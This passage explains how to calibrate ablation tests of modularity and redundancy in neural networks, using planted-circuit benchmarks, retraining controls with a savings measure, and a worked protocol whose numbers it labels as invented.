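Researchers can check a test by running it on networks whose organisation they already know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer. The structure of these transformers is known exactly, but they are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic transformers to follow known circuits. Their benchmark has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the Mary–John circuit. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and penalised the model if a swap inside the circuit failed to change the output as the known program required, or if a swap outside the circuit made the output wrong.

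These models are poor tests for redundancy. Each performs one task with one known circuit, and Gupta and colleagues describe no planted backups. The models' training also discourages backups, because a backup would stop a swap inside the circuit from changing the output. The known circuits are only approximate, since ablating components outside them had no effect with mean ablation but did with zero ablation.

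Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built redundancy into a toy transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. In the OR version, the next step turns the sum of their outputs, x, into 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which equals 1 if either head is active. They tested three standard methods that search for components whose removal matters. Two found only one of the heads, and the third, which estimates each effect separately, found neither. When they started with both heads ablated and searched for components whose restoration mattered, all three methods found both.

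Calibrating a test for modularity requires more than one task. A researcher could plant separate circuits for addition and spelling in one network, then make a second version with a clone of the addition circuit, so that either copy is enough. Another pair of networks would use one shared circuit for both tasks, with and without a clone, which completes the four combinations of modularity and redundancy described earlier. A sound test should show that cloning increases redundancy and leaves the separation between tasks unchanged. If the network with separate circuits scores as more modular without the clone than with it, the test is measuring the absence of backups.

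The calibration should also include a clone whose signal adds to the original's, since that pair shows no interaction. Further training to make the networks realistic could remove the clone or give it another role, so the researcher should check the clone again afterwards.

### Retraining after ablation

Some studies retrain a network after an ablation to see whether it recovers. Meyes and colleagues removed 25% of the filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern) from sensitive layers of the image classifier VGG-19, then froze the earlier layers and retrained the rest. After one pass through the training data, top-five accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes) was within one percentage point of its original level. When they alternated ablation and retraining until about 80% of a layer's filters were gone, accuracy was still within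 four points of that level.

Meyes and colleagues suggest that the remaining network can represent most of the necessary information. But one pass through ImageNet covers about 1.2 million labelled images, so the network could also have relearned a great deal. They had no comparison network to distinguish these possibilities.

After an ablation, new learning can look exactly like recovery from a surviving copy. In a memory model from *What should we forget?* (2025), ablating a third of the storage locations lowered accuracy for their contents from 0.947 to 0.502, which is chance. Accuracy returned to 0.939 when the same material kept appearing but did not recover at all when it never appeared again, so the recovery came from new experience.

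A better measure compares the ablated network with one that never had the function:

Savings = 1 − (steps the ablated network needs) / (steps the comparison network needs)

*Lost but not erased* (2026) used this idea to look for traces of a forgotten language in speech models. It retrained models that had once learned the language, along with comparison models, and counted the training steps each needed to reach a set accuracy. The models with earlier exposure learned faster. To locate the advantage, it swapped layers between the two kinds of model, briefly adapted the combined layers to each other, and repeated the relearning test.

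A study that measures how quickly an ablated network relearns a task should compare it with a network that has the same architecture, general training and ablated components, but was never trained on the task. Without this comparison, fast relearning could come from related skills. If the first network does relearn the task faster than the comparison network learns it, useful information survived the ablation, but this doesn't show that the intact network could use that information as a backup.

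Another control is to limit what the network can relearn after the ablation. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) disabled one pathway in a recurrent network and retrained only the output layer. Performance partly recovered on a task that required matching items after a delay, but stayed close to chance on most versions of a parity task. A small output layer can learn little by itself, so this recovery is better evidence that information survived the ablation than recovery after retraining the whole network would be. The failure on parity is less informative, because the information might survive in a form that the output layer cannot decode.

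The ablation must also stay in place during retraining. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), a language model lost its ability to do a number-comparison task after training on corrupted data, then relearned the task in three passes through the original data. The attention heads that had supported the task regained their roles. If an ablated component can recover in this way, the network's recovery is not evidence that another component took over.

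### A worked protocol

The networks and numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains network P with a new loss and network Q with an ordinary one, then zeroes attention heads 3.1 and 3.2 in each. The probability of a correct sum falls from 95% to 55% in P but only from 99.8% to 99.7% in Q. Performance on spelling hardly changes in either network. P seems to have a module for addition that Q lacks.

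The researcher first checks the procedure on planted networks, where it identifies the right combination of modularity and redundancy in 19 of 20 cases. The researcher then tests ten copies of P and ten of Q, all with equal capacity and training, on prompts where the correct answer leads by about 4 logits in both. The researcher locates the addition heads separately in each copy and uses mean ablation, after checking that refitted probes recover the target equally poorly in P and Q.

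To find possible backups, the researcher ablates the addition heads, then ablates other heads one at a time, testing both tasks each time. The table shows the average drop in logits on new prompts.

| Ablation | P, addition | P, spelling | Q, addition | Q, spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 3.1 and 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Addition heads, located by function | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
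| Random heads, same number and layer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Suspected backups | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Addition heads and suspected backups | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Addition heads and other random heads | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Locating the heads by function reduces the difference in addition losses from 2.5 to 2.2 logits, so mismatched heads explain only part of the difference. Ablating the random heads does equally little damage in both networks, which is evidence against general fragility as the explanation. Ablating the addition heads harms addition 10 times as much as spelling in P and 8 times as much in Q, so single ablations make the two networks look about equally selective.

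The joint ablation reverses the first conclusion. In P, ablating either group of heads alone has little effect on spelling, but ablating both lowers it by 3.2 logits, an interaction of 2.8. The addition heads can therefore support spelling too, which a backup hid in the single ablations. In Q, the joint ablation removes most of the lead on addition but still has little effect on spelling. The spelling loss is larger in every copy of P than in any copy of Q, which would happen by chance in about 1 of 185,000 cases.

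The researcher then tests the other direction by ablating Q's spelling heads together with its addition backups. Spelling loses 3.1 logits and addition only 0.2. Q therefore has separate components for the two tasks and a backup for addition, while P uses some of the same components for both.

Retraining tests whether P also has a dormant copy of its addition circuit. With the addition heads still ablated, P relearns addition in 950 steps, compared with 1,000 for a network that never learned it. This 5% reduction gives little reason to think a copy survived. Q's addition heads could still contribute to spelling unnoticed if Q has a hidden backup, so the researcher extends the search to pairs of heads before calling Q more modular.
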